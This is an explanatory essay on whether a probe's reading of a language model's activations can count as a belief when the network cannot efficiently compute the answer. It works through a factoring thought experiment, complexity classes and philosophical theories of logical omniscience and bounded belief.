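# What It Means for a Model to Believe Something It Cannot Efficiently Compute

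## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Language models such as Claude and Gemini are neural networks. Researchers who want to know what such a model takes to be true can ask it, but its answer may be mistaken or misleading. Some instead record the numbers the network computes as it processes a sentence, and train a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the sentence is true. When the probe predicts well, many people say that the network believes the sentence, or knows it. That description becomes doubtful when working out whether the sentence is true would take more computation than the network can do.

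A hypothetical experiment shows the difficulty. A language model takes in a 617-digit number, the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. A probe on the model's internal activations predicts with 90% accuracy whether the smaller prime ends in 3. The smaller prime ends in 3 for exactly half of the test numbers, so guessing would score 50%. Without this balancing, a probe that always answered "no" would score about 75%, because large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. The product's last digit doesn't help, because each possible last digit can come from four pairs of endings that are about equally common. For example, a product ending in 1 can come from factors ending in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9.

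There are four possible explanations for the 90%.

- The network computed the answer: it found the factor, or at least its last digit, by some method that works for numbers in general.
- The network memorised the answer, because the number and its factors appeared together in its training data.
- The network registered a cue that correlates with the answer. Suppose the program that built the test drew primes ending in 3 from a slightly lower range. Their products would be smaller on average, and the leading digits would often give the answer away.
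- The probe did the work. The network's internal numbers carry the digits of the input in some form, so the probe may have found the pattern in the leading digits by itself, while the network did nothing except pass the digits along.

Cues can predict the answer surprisingly well. If the test had used whole numbers drawn at random, with no balancing, the rule "answer yes if the number is odd and divisible by 3" would be right about 94% of the time, since 3 is by far the most common smallest factor that ends in 3. Always answering "no" would be right about 77% of the time. Someone who applied the rule would beat the invented probe without factoring any numbers.

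### Networks and probes

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then go through a series of layers, up to a hundred or so in large models, and each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. One run from the input through the last layer is a forward pass, and it yields a probability for every possible next token. The amount of computation in a forward pass depends on the input's length and hardly at all on the question's difficulty. For example, the model does about as much computation on a product of two large primes as on a string of zeros with the same number of tokens.

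A model can do more computation by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text it produces before it answers. Each token takes another pass through the model and becomes part of the input for later passes, which can build on what earlier ones wrote.

The simplest kind of probe uses a weighted sum of the activations at some layer. It computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a single number, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The experimenter chooses *w* and *b* to fit examples with known answers, then measures accuracy on examples not used for fitting. In the factoring case, the experimenter knows the answers without factoring anything because they picked the primes first and multiplied them, so they can fit the probe to answers that the network may never have contained.

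### Propositions, beliefs and credences

A proposition is a claim that is true or false. For example, "1591 is divisible by 43" is a true proposition, because 37 × 43 = 1591. In the ordinary sense, to believe a proposition is to take it to be true and to reason and act accordingly. Belief comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Knowledge also requires that the proposition be true and that the believer not be right just by luck.

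Arithmetic makes all these notions harder to apply, because a number's digits determine its factors. A sensible person who saw the 617-digit number, and knew how the experimenter had balanced the test, would have a credence of 0.5 that the smallest factor ends in 3. But the standard formal theories imply that this person already believes the right answer, because they assume that people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs (logical omniscience). A probe's output also looks like a credence, since it is a number between 0 and 1. Part of the question is whether it is the network's credence or only the probe's.

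### Polynomial and exponential time

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses multiplication and factoring to explain the main distinction. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, or roughly 95,000 small multiplications for the two primes in the invented case. Factoring their product by trying every possible divisor could take about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. School multiplication runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed power of *n* bounds the number of steps, and theorists call such methods efficient. Trying every divisor takes exponential time, so each extra digit multiplies the work by a constant factor.

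The fastest classical method in practical use, the general number field sieve, falls between the two. Its running time for a number *N* grows roughly as exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^{1/3} (ln ln *N*)^{2/3}). For a 617-digit number, that is about 10³⁵ steps, far fewer than trial division needs but still too many to be feasible.

Theorists define efficient computation as polynomial time partly because this definition is stable. Changing the type of machine rarely changes whether a problem counts as efficiently solvable, and an efficient method that calls another efficient method as a subroutine remains efficient. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, but replies that polynomial time has matched practical feasibility remarkably often. The objection is stronger for a network because its number of layers is fixed, so what matters is whether it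 can complete the computation for the input sizes it actually receives.

P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time method can answer. NP contains those where a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check efficiently, and coNP those where a "no" does. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) explains that a yes-or-no question about a number's smallest factor lies in both NP and coNP, because anyone given the prime factors can quickly check either answer. This makes factoring unusual, since problems in both classes tend to turn out easy, and Recht can name only three that still lack an efficient method.

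In general, finding one digit of a number's smallest prime factor is not much easier than finding the whole factor. Suppose a machine always answered correctly, for any number, whether the smallest prime factor ends in 3. For 1591 it answers "no". For 1591 multiplied by 13, a prime that does end in 3, it answers "yes", so 13 is now the smallest factor and the smallest factor of 1591 must be larger than 13. With 23 the answer is again "yes"; with 43 it is "no". The factor therefore lies between 23 and 43, and a few divisions find 37. (Had the first answer been "yes", multiplying by primes that end in 7 would work the same way.) Halving the range like this takes about a thousand questions for a 617-digit number, so a perfect answerer would break RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. The argument does not carry over to the invented probe, which is right 90% of the time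 on products of exactly two primes.

### Four senses of "cannot efficiently compute"

"Cannot efficiently compute" can mean that no efficient method exists for a whole family of questions, such as "does the smallest prime factor of *N* end in 3?" for every *N*. Because this is a claim about all possible algorithms, only a proof can establish it. Theorists have proved it for some problems, such as deciding who wins from a given chess position on a board of any size, but not for factoring.

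"Cannot efficiently compute" can mean that nobody knows an efficient method. This is a claim about what people know at a given time, and a discovery could make it false at any time. It also leaves open, at least in principle, that a network has learned an efficient method in training that no person has written down.

A third meaning is that an efficient method exists but does not fit in a forward pass. An example is testing whether a number is prime, a problem that, as Recht notes, mathematicians proved to be in P only in 2002. For a 617-digit number, the usual fast test does about two thousand squarings, each starting from the result of the one before. A hundred-layer network has far fewer sequential steps than that, and no one knows how to shorten the chain enough to fit.

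Finally, the phrase can describe a particular model that could answer if it wrote out more steps. For example, it might fail to find the smallest prime factor of 1591 in a single pass but succeed by writing out trial divisions by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 37. That the model can find the answer this way does not imply that the answer is anywhere in its activations before it starts writing.

None of the four applies to a stored answer to a single question. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Weis (2026) factored it on September 19, 2026 with the help of Claude and printed both primes, each of which ends in 9, in *RSA-896*. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, which is roughly a billion seconds on one graphics processor. A large model's forward pass on a number of that length takes a few GPU-seconds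 at most. Yet a network that had Weis's page in its training data could correctly answer "no" in one pass to "does the smallest factor end in 3?" For any single question, a trivial program can print the right answer, so claims about what a network cannot efficiently compute have to be about families of questions.

But no network could memorise the answers for more than a negligible fraction of the products of two primes of the size in the invented case, because there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ of them. If the experimenter draws fresh primes at random for each test, memorisation cannot explain correct answers.

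### What is known about factoring in December 2026

AI systems have recently settled several old questions in this area, so which of the four senses applies to factoring could have changed. As of early December 2026, no one has published a classical polynomial-time method for factoring or proved that none exists. Shor's quantum algorithm factors in polynomial time, but *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), which applies neural models to products of two primes, notes that the algorithm needs fault-tolerant quantum computers that do not exist yet. P versus NP is also still open, though Eisele reports that in November a research version of Claude found a proof separating VP from VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP.

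Mathematicians can now prove more than they could before. In October OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes it as the claim that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Within days Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, used some of the same techniques to give a computer-checked proof that a method without randomness can find the smallest prime factor of *N* in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *N*. The best earlier bound for such methods was about *N*^{1/5}. In late November Google Research posted a proof that a randomised method which never errs achieves the same type of growth as the number field sieve, whose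 own speed has been derived only under unproved assumptions. The corresponding proved bound had stood since 1992, as 杨 (2026) reported in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*.

None of this makes it feasible to factor a 617-digit number. Google's method is useless in practice because the constant in its exponent is 105, against about 1.92 for the sieve. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm stops being an exhaustive search only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses. A method can be a great theoretical advance without helping on any input that fits in a computer, let alone in a forward pass.

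Rumours in November that AI had broken RSA were false, as Martin (2026) found in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) explained the result behind the rumours, a quantum algorithm for a different family of problems that some newer encryption standards rely on.

So the invented network cannot efficiently compute its answer in the sense that nobody knows an efficient method, and every known method takes far more computation than its forward pass provides. By the formula for the sieve, factoring a 617-digit number takes about thirty billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. A flaw in how the experimenter built the test is a far more likely explanation of the 90% than a general method inside the network, though such a method is conceivable.

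### The question

Suppose a probe predicts better than chance, on new examples, whether propositions from some family are true, but the network cannot efficiently compute the answers, in a stated sense. Does the probe's reading reveal a belief of the network, a heuristic in it, or nothing about it?

The verdict is belief if the network itself has a state that represents the proposition's truth, rather than something correlated with it. Computing the answer could produce such a state, and so could remembering it. The verdict is a heuristic if the network has encoded an easily computed cue that often gives the right answer but does not guarantee it, such as the size of the number in the invented case. If the probe computed the prediction itself, the reading shows only that the network's activations carry the input. The same question underlies the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which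 is how to extract what a model knows, whether or not the model reports it.

The exact boundaries between these verdicts are open to dispute. We might attribute a credence of 0.9 in the proposition to a network that relied on the size cue in everything it did afterward, even though it had computed nothing about factors. If a network calculated the right digit at one layer and never used it again, it is not obvious that it would believe anything.

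## Belief without knowing every consequence

Logicians faced the problem of propositions that are hard to compute long before researchers trained probes on models, because the standard theory of belief in logic implies that people already believe everything that follows from their beliefs. The theory, which goes back to a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, represents a person's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Someone who is unsure whether it is raining in Oslo considers possible some worlds where it is raining there and some where it isn't. A person believes a proposition if it is true in every world they consider possible, and they learn something by ruling worlds out.

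In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella give the formal definition of belief. An agent believes φ if and only if φ is true at every world the agent considers possible.

Suppose an agent believes φ and also believes that if φ, then ψ. Both are true in every world in *W*′, and the ordinary rules of logic hold in every possible world, so ψ is also true in every world in *W*′. The agent therefore believes ψ. A proof is a series of such steps, so the agent also believes the last line of any proof from its beliefs, however long. It believes every logical truth too, because logical truths hold in every possible world. Philosophers usually think that the truths of arithmetic do as well. If so, every agent has a true belief about the last digit of the smallest prime factor of every whole number greater than 1.

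The theory survives because it gets many cases right. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal give the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a moose and believes that it is larger than a golf ball, though the thought has never crossed their mind. A good revision of the theory should still count easy consequences like this one as beliefs, but not the hard ones.

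Some restrictions on an agent's reasoning do not exclude the consequences that are hard to compute. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how many layers of "Ann knows that Ben knows that..." an agent can handle. Within that limit, agents still believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Factoring involves no beliefs about beliefs, so the limit does not affect it.

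### Confirming a product and finding its factors

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the standard example in 1991, and Aaronson takes it up. Someone asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 can probably answer within seconds, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Asked for the prime factors of 1591, the same person will probably start dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and reach 37 on the twelfth try. Yet both answers contain the same information, that 1591 is the product of 43 and 37. If having information means being able to produce it within five seconds, whether this person has it depends on which question they are asked. Stalnaker wanted to say what people know when nobody is asking them anything, and testing their ability to answer questions gives conflicting results.

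The difference is between checking an answer and finding one, the same distinction that defines NP. The question about 43 × 37 includes the factors, so the person only has to check them. The same is true of any sentence that names the factors. A fairer test for a theory of belief is a sentence that leaves them out, such as "the smallest prime factor of 1591 ends in 7". We can call this the ending claim, and "43 × 37 = 1591" the product claim.

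Ignorance about words explains some apparent failures of logical omniscience, but it does not help much with 1591. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* describes someone walking around in a T-shirt who says they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They know how warm it is, but not how the Fahrenheit scale works. In the 1591 case, the person knows what "prime", "factor" and "1591" mean, and the ending claim follows from those meanings, so a theory on which people believe every consequence of their beliefs still implies that they believe it.

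Schwarz thinks the hard cases are more like a weak chess player making a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend then explains where the opponent's bishop can go, that the player must reply with one of two moves, and that both lose. The player already knew each of these facts but had not put them together.

### Four ways to block the inference

The crudest repair drops possible worlds and defines the agent's beliefs as the sentences on a list. For 1591, the theorist includes the product claim and leaves out the ending claim. This gives the right verdict, but only because the theorist chose the sentences to produce it. Aaronson objects that such a list does not help explain how or why anyone knows anything. It also gives no reason to expect that someone who believes "it is sunny and windy" will believe "it is sunny".

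Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's awareness approach, from 1988, keeps the worlds and adds a condition. The agent believes φ if φ is true at every world in *W*′ and belongs to a set of sentences the agent is aware of. This works well for a person who has never heard of prime numbers, and for anyone who has never considered the ending claim. But a person becomes aware of the ending claim as soon as an experimenter asks about it. Since the claim is true in every possible world, both conditions then hold, and the theory implies that the person believes it before they have done any division. A theorist could keep the claim out of the awareness set until the person has done the division, but then "aware of" would just mean "has worked out", and the set would be another handwritten list.

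A third approach adds impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. An impossible world amounts to a list of the sentences that are true there, and the list may be inconsistent or incomplete. Someone who believes only the product claim considers possible a world where the product claim is true and the ending claim is not. The derivation of omniscience then fails, because it depends on the rules of logic holding in every world. Schwarz asks what these worlds are supposed to be like. It is implausible that the chess player who thought the move was safe had in mind a situation where the bishop could not move, or one where its move was no threat. The same difficulty arises for 1591, since a person halfway through the divisions is not imagining that 37 ends in some other digit.

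The fourth approach, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi published in 1994, gives the agent an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The agent knows the sentence if the algorithm returns "yes". The algorithm is sound if it returns "yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "no" only for sentences that are false in at least one of them. Without the soundness requirement, the definition gives belief instead of knowledge. An agent whose algorithm can multiply but can't search for factors knows the product claim but not the ending claim.

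But the definition sets no limit on time. An agent who can do trial division will eventually reach "yes", so by this definition it already knows the ending claim and the last digit of the smallest factor of a 617-digit number. The logician Ho Ngoc Duc fixed this by adding a time limit, so that an agent can know something within one second or within one hour. That gives infinitely many kinds of knowledge where people ordinarily speak of one. At the other extreme, an algorithm that returns "?" to everything is sound, so soundness doesn't guarantee even minimal competence.

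The four approaches differ less than they seem to. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. The proof shows how little each approach constrains what an agent can know. With lists, the theorist writes down those sentences. With impossible worlds, the agent considers only one world possible, and exactly those sentences are true there. With algorithms, the program returns "yes" only for those sentences. With awareness, the agent considers no worlds possible, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them, and the agent knows exactly the sentences it is aware of.

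Halpern and Pucella add that the four approaches are no longer equivalent if the agent has to consider at least one logically possible world. Awareness and impossible worlds then cannot represent someone who believes a contradiction, while lists and algorithms still can. All four can describe the person with 1591, but only algorithmic knowledge can explain why the person believes one claim and not the other, and only if someone specifies which algorithm the agent has and how long it may run.

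### Levels of belief

Another way to limit reasoning is to count its steps. Lakemeyer and Levesque, in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, sort an agent's beliefs into levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At level 0 the agent believes the sentences in its knowledge base and little else, and each further level adds one round of inference.

This result comes from worlds with three truth values. In such a world a simple sentence can be true, false, or \*, which means that both the sentence and its negation have support. Suppose the agent believes "the train is late or the meeting is off" and "the train is not late or the meeting is off". Together, these beliefs imply that the meeting is off. But both also have support in a world where "the train is late" has the value \* and the meeting is not off. The agent can consider this world possible, so at level 0 it does not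 believe that the meeting is off. To get to level 1, the theorist removes every world that depends on a \* in this way. If "the train is late" has an ordinary truth value, both beliefs can have support only if the meeting is off. The theorist therefore removes the world where the meeting is not off, and the agent now believes that the meeting is off.

Lakemeyer and Levesque had proved that each removal corresponds exactly to one round of resolution, a standard inference rule that combines "*p* or *b*" with "not *p* or *d*" to give "*b* or *d*". Beliefs at every level follow logically from the knowledge base, and every consequence of the knowledge base is believed at some level. For a fixed level, a computer can compute what the agent believes in time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base, provided each sentence in it is short. The polynomial can be very large, since a round of resolution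 can roughly square the number of sentences.

To apply this to 1591, a theorist would write the rules of binary multiplication into the knowledge base. Given the digits of 43 and 37, each step of the multiplication determines the next, so the product claim follows by simple steps. The ending claim takes more inference because the digits of the factors are unknown and the agent has to rule out every other possibility. So an agent can believe the product claim at a level too low for it to believe the ending claim. No one knows of a fixed level that is enough for all numbers. If one existed, the tractability result would provide a polynomial-time method for factoring.

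The newer logic adds beliefs about beliefs. An agent that does not believe a claim at level 1 has no opinion at level 1 about whether it would believe the claim at level 2, since finding out would take level-2 work. That is often realistic, but a person who has learned trial division can say immediately that two minutes of work would settle the ending claim. In this logic, an agent that believes neither the claim nor its negation at one level can't believe that the next level would settle it.

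*The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (Chen, Saffidine and Schwering, 2018) studies another way to define a level, which counts case splits. Suppose an agent knows that Sally's father is Frank or Fred, and that her father is rich. At level 0 it does not conclude that Frank or Fred is rich, but at level 1 it may consider each possible father separately, and it reaches the conclusion in both cases. For a fixed level *k*, a known procedure takes time proportional to at most 2ᵏ*n*ᵏ⁺³, where *n* is the combined length of the knowledge base and the question.

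But if the level is part of the input and the number of things the agent can split on is not fixed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Deciding whether the conclusion follows at all, with no limit on the reasoning, is in coNP, which theorists believe is a smaller class. The limit makes the problem harder because, as Chen and colleagues explain, case splits become a scarce resource that the agent has to use on the right things in the right order. Working out what a limited reasoner believes can therefore be difficult, since it can take more computation to find out whether the reasoner would reach a conclusion than to find out whether the conclusion follows.

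Levels also measure the wrong kind of effort in some cases. A conclusion may be two steps away and still hard to find, because thousands of other two-step inferences lead elsewhere. Someone may instantly produce the conclusion of a very long proof because they remember it.

### Believing what one can easily compute

No rule for a single, unified state of belief can require agents to believe the obvious consequences of their beliefs while leaving the rest open. Elga and Rayo (2021) prove this for credences in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Suppose *A*₁ obviously entails *A*₂, *A*₂ obviously entails *A*₃, and so on up to *A*ₙ. A sensible agent should be at least as confident of each sentence as of the one before, so it must be at least as confident of *A*ₙ as of *A*₁, even if the chain is a thousand-line proof that nobody has read. The same argument works for all-or-nothing belief.

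The philosopher Zeynep Soysal, one of the three authors who discuss the driver and the moose, has built a model that avoids this collapse. It starts from the connection between belief and action. Soysal describes a woman called Ola who has never thought about the number 19,822 but can immediately say what it is plus 2. It would be odd to say that Ola did not know the answer until someone asked, because she could have used it at any time, for example to work out a bill. But Ola may know that her school has 6,299 students, and order the right number of books, without knowing that the number is prime. Soysal concludes that people already believe what they can easily compute, because they can already act on it.

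In the model, the agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?", and there is a threshold ε, which is a short time such as a few seconds. There are possible worlds and also impossible ones, with no restriction on which sentences can be true together at an impossible world. The agent considers a world possible if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Every sentence to which the algorithm returns "yes" within ε is true there.
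- No sentence to which the algorithm returns "no" within ε is true there.

Belief is truth in all the worlds the agent considers possible, just as it was for Hintikka.

It follows that the agent believes φ exactly when its algorithm returns "yes" to φ within ε. If it does, the first condition makes φ true in every world the agent considers possible. For the converse, there is an impossible world where the only true sentences are those that get a "yes" in time. It meets both conditions, so the agent considers it possible. Anything the agent believes must be true there, and so must get a "yes" in time. Knowledge also requires the algorithm's answer to be correct.

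The algorithm can answer through behaviour instead of words. Soysal counts as a "yes" any behaviour that would tend to satisfy the agent's desires if the sentence and the agent's other beliefs were true. A baseball outfielder who runs to the right spot believes that the ball will land there, even if they could not describe the spot, but one who would have to calculate for three hours does not.

To describe agents who are competent at logic, Soysal adds constraints on the algorithm. For example, if it would eventually return "yes" to each of two sentences, it must eventually return "yes" to "both are true", with little extra time. Agents who meet these constraints still aren't logically omniscient, because the time adds up. Suppose the threshold is three seconds and an agent needs two seconds to confirm each of two products. It believes each product claim separately, but confirming both may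 take more than four seconds, in which case it doesn't yet believe that both are true. In a long enough chain of obvious steps, the total time passes any threshold.

Soysal's verdict on 1591 depends on the person. Someone who spots (40 + 3)(40 − 3) believes the product claim, but does not believe the ending claim if they need a minute of division to find 37. Someone who remembers the factors from school believes both. Memory counts as one of the algorithm's methods, so the model does not require a proof or a calculation behind every belief.

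### What "easily" has to mean

For a question about a single number, "easily" has to mean within a specific amount of time, because "in polynomial time" applies only to families of questions. Soysal suggests a few seconds and follows Stalnaker in letting the exact limit vary with context. So a person can count as believing only the product claim in a quick-fire quiz but both claims in a written exam.

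A language model's budget should be measured in steps rather than seconds. If the model can find 37 only by writing out trial divisions, it believes the ending claim on a budget of a few hundred tokens but not on a budget of one forward pass. A researcher who applies a probe before the model has written anything should use the smaller budget.

The budget also has to cover everything between the question and the response, including choosing a method. Aaronson gives the example of "Is 432,150 composite?" Someone who notices the final 0 can answer at once, but someone who treats it as just another large number may take minutes, even though they know that numbers ending in 0 are divisible by 10. On Soysal's account, the test is what this person would do in the time allowed, not whether a short method exists.

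A quick answer alone does not show whether someone computed the truth or guessed. Suppose someone follows the unfounded rule that any number ending in 1 has a smallest prime factor ending in 7. They say "yes" to the ending claim within a second, so by Soysal's definition they believe it. That seems fair, since people believe many things for bad reasons. But the answer is also correct, so they meet Soysal's minimal condition for knowledge.

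Soysal grants that knowledge probably takmore than this and mentions a common proposal that the algorithm must also be right in nearby possible worlds. This adds nothing for arithmetic, because the ending claim is true in every possible world, and a rule that outputs "yes" for it is therefore right in all of them. The rule's error shows up only when it is tested on another number. For example, 2021 ends in 1, but its smallest prime factor is 43.

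On Soysal's account, the network in the factoring experiment could believe that a number's smaller prime ends in 3 based on the size cue, provided it acted on the cue, for instance by giving 3 as the last digit when asked. A signal that never affects what the network does would not be a belief, however accurately a probe could read it.

### Families of questions

Aaronson proposes to judge knowledge by whole families of questions, and he introduces the idea with a puzzle about primes. When he wrote in 2011, the largest known prime was 2^{43112609} − 1. Let *p*′ be the first prime larger than that. This definition picks out exactly one number, and it is easy to write a program that is guaranteed to find it. Why, then, does *p*′ not count as a larger known prime?

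Most mathematicians would accept a number of the form 2ᵏ − 1 as a known prime, given a proof that it was prime, even if its digits would not fit on Earth. Unwritten digits therefore can't be the reason that the next prime after it, *p*′, doesn't count as known. Aaronson suggests that the difference lies in the available algorithms. One method takes any *k* and produces the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits, but he knew of no comparably fast method that provably finds *p*′. A proof of Cramér's conjecture, which says that the gaps between primes are always small, would supply one, and *p*′ would then become a known prime although nobody had calculated it.

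The same idea applies to 1591. The questions "Is 1591 equal to 43 × 37?" and "What are the prime factors of 1591?" have answers with the same content, but they are different kinds of question. People know a fast method for checking whether *N* equals *a* × *b*, but not for finding the prime factors of *N*. On this view, knowing an answer means knowing how to answer questions of that kind in a reasonable amount of time. Aaronson points out that people already talk this way when they ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge.

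This kind of knowledge can include its own consequences without becoming omniscience. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham listed rules for building functions that are efficient to compute. The rules start from simple operations such as addition and multiplication, allow one function's output to be another's input, and permit a limited form of repetition. They produce exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. An agent that knew how to compute all of these functions would still not know how to factor large numbers, unless factoring has an efficient method.

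One of three objections Aaronson himself raises to the proposal is that if an agent already knows how to compute everything that is computable in polynomial time, it is hard to see how it could learn a new algorithm. He replies that an agent can have an ability without knowing that it does, or without knowing which problem a given method solves.

A second difficulty is that every question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is a case of "is *N* composite?", which people find hard, and of "is *N* composite, given that it ends in 0?", which they find easy. Aaronson answers that a person knows the answer if they have a fast method for some family and recognise that the question belongs to it.

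The third objection is about size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant, so complexity theory does not explain why someone who knows the rules would fail to play perfectly. He replies that growth rates usually match practical difficulty, but he does not think the theory has solved the problem of omniscience. The objection is stronger for factoring 1591, where trial division takes only twelve steps.

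The proposal also has trouble with single stored facts. Suppose again that a network has memorised the factors of RSA-896 but has no method for any other number of that size. If the relevant family has to be "what is the smallest prime factor of *N*?", the network does not know the answer for RSA-896. That is hard to accept, because people know plenty of isolated facts, such as their own phone numbers. If a family can consist of one question, the network does know the answer, but then requiring a family adds nothing.

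One solution is to vary the question instead of the number. An agent that knows the factors of RSA-896 should be able to say whether the smaller one ends in 9, whether it is larger than 10¹⁰⁰, and what remainder it leaves when divided by 7. Answering many such questions correctly would be evidence that the agent can use the factors, though not that it can factor numbers itself. Answering correctly under only one wording would suggest that it has stored a string of text.

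### Belief relative to a question or an occasion

Some philosophers treat this dependence on wording as part of belief itself. On their view, people believe propositions as answers to questions, and someone can believe a proposition as the answer to one question but not another. Kipper and colleagues use the example of Chip, whose bank card has the security code 107. Chip believes that the code is 107 in answer to "What is the code?", but he need not believe that it is prime in answer to "Is the code prime?", even though 107 is prime.

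These theories usually represent a question as a way of dividing the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. This creates a serious problem for arithmetic. "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1591?" has the same correct answer in every possible world, so it puts all the worlds into a single group. "What are the prime factors of 1591?" does the same, so these theories treat the two as one question. Kipper and colleagues point out that, on these theories, an agent who believes any answer to a question also believes every necessarily true answer to it. They also raise an objection that does not depend on necessary truths. "The code is prime" is a partial answer to "What is the code?", and it follows from "The code is 107". So these theories imply that Chip, in answer to that question, believes the code is prime after all.

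They also doubt that a question's difficulty can be measured by how many possibilities it distinguishes. Specifying a chess position takes about 133 bits, but any player can read it off the board. Whether the position contains a forced checkmate is a single bit, yet it may take far too long to work out.

Their alternative makes belief relative to circumstances and to the agent's algorithm. Each sentence comes with a set of normal circumstances in which a believer should be able to act on it. An option is bad, given the sentence, if another option would never turn out worse and would sometimes turn out better, supposing the sentence were true. The agent believes the sentence if its algorithm never chooses a bad option in any of those circumstances within the time available. For the product claim, the circumstances might include being asked whether 43 × 37 is 1591. For a claim about prime factors,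 they might include being asked for the factors. An algorithm can answer the first question correctly and fail on the second, so a person can believe the product claim without believing the claim about prime factors.

This also explains why beliefs tend to come in groups. Most people who can tell that 294 is divisible by 6 can tell that it is divisible by 2, because the usual test for 6 includes the test for 2. Someone who had memorised the multiples of 6 might not be able to tell that. So the beliefs that accompany a correct answer are evidence about how the agent got it. Kipper and colleagues have so far worked out their account only for full belief and leave credences for later.

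Elga and Rayo start from credences and a decision. In their example, Moriarty will set off a bomb in a few seconds unless Watson solves a difficult logic problem, and the solution is on a note within Watson's reach. Looking at the note is obviously reasonable. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so under that theory Watson is already certain of the solution and gains nothing by looking.

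Their remedy is to divide a person's state of mind into fragments, which they represent with a table. Each row pairs a type of situation with a set of credences. Suppose a crossword solver is stuck on a six-letter word that ends in MT. The solver would spell "dreamt" correctly in an essay and would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. The row for those situations assigns a high credence to the spelling, while the row for staring at the blanks assigns it a low one. Each row is consistent in itself, and the person acts on whichever row fits the situation. The solver still believes that "dreamt" is spelled this way, because belief depends on the whole table rather than on any one row.

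Stalnaker's example fits the same pattern. The relevant information is available in the row for being asked about 43 × 37, but not in the row for being asked for factors. Elga and Rayo still have to explain how a consistent row can leave out a necessary truth. For logic, they treat the missing information as information about language, since there are possible worlds in which people use "and" or "not" differently. When a person attends to a few sentences, the obvious logical facts about them become available. Thinking consists in attending to one part of a problem after another and keeping what one learns. Logical competence requires every obvious step to be available in some row, but no row has to contain all of them, so the chain of obvious steps no longer leads to omniscience.

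Even this is a demanding standard for people. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a poker player considering whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. If the player's credences for an ace, a heart and the ace of hearts are 4/52, 13/52 and 1/52, the theory requires a credence of exactly 16/52 for "an ace or a heart", but many sensible players would not have that credence.

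Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude. The chess player can usually combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models Schwarz knows of do not account for that. Schwarz thinks of the mind as a store that holds information in many formats. To use the information, a person has to retrieve it in a format they can use. Retrieval can fail because the store is badly indexed or because the conversion is too hard, and there may be no simple general theory of when it fails. Factoring is a clear example of a hard conversion. Anything that stores a 617-digit product of two primes also stores the primes, but in a format from which nobody can feasibly retrieve them.

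## Degrees of belief in claims too costly to settle

People who can't work out whether a claim is true often still have a view about how likely it is. A programmer who needs a prime of about 100 digits usually tests random numbers until one passes. To estimate how many tests this will take, the programmer needs to know what fraction of the candidates are prime. That fraction is a natural choice for the programmer's credence that an untested candidate is prime. But the candidate's digits already determine whether it is prime, so it is not obvious how any credence other than 0 or 1 could be right.

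### Why every mathematical truth gets probability 1

Standard probability theory allows only probabilities of 0 and 1 for mathematical claims, even those too costly to settle. The probability of a proposition is the total weight of the possible worlds where it is true, so if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every possible world, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A reasoner who follows the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated any digits of π. If the claim is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so the claim has probability 0.

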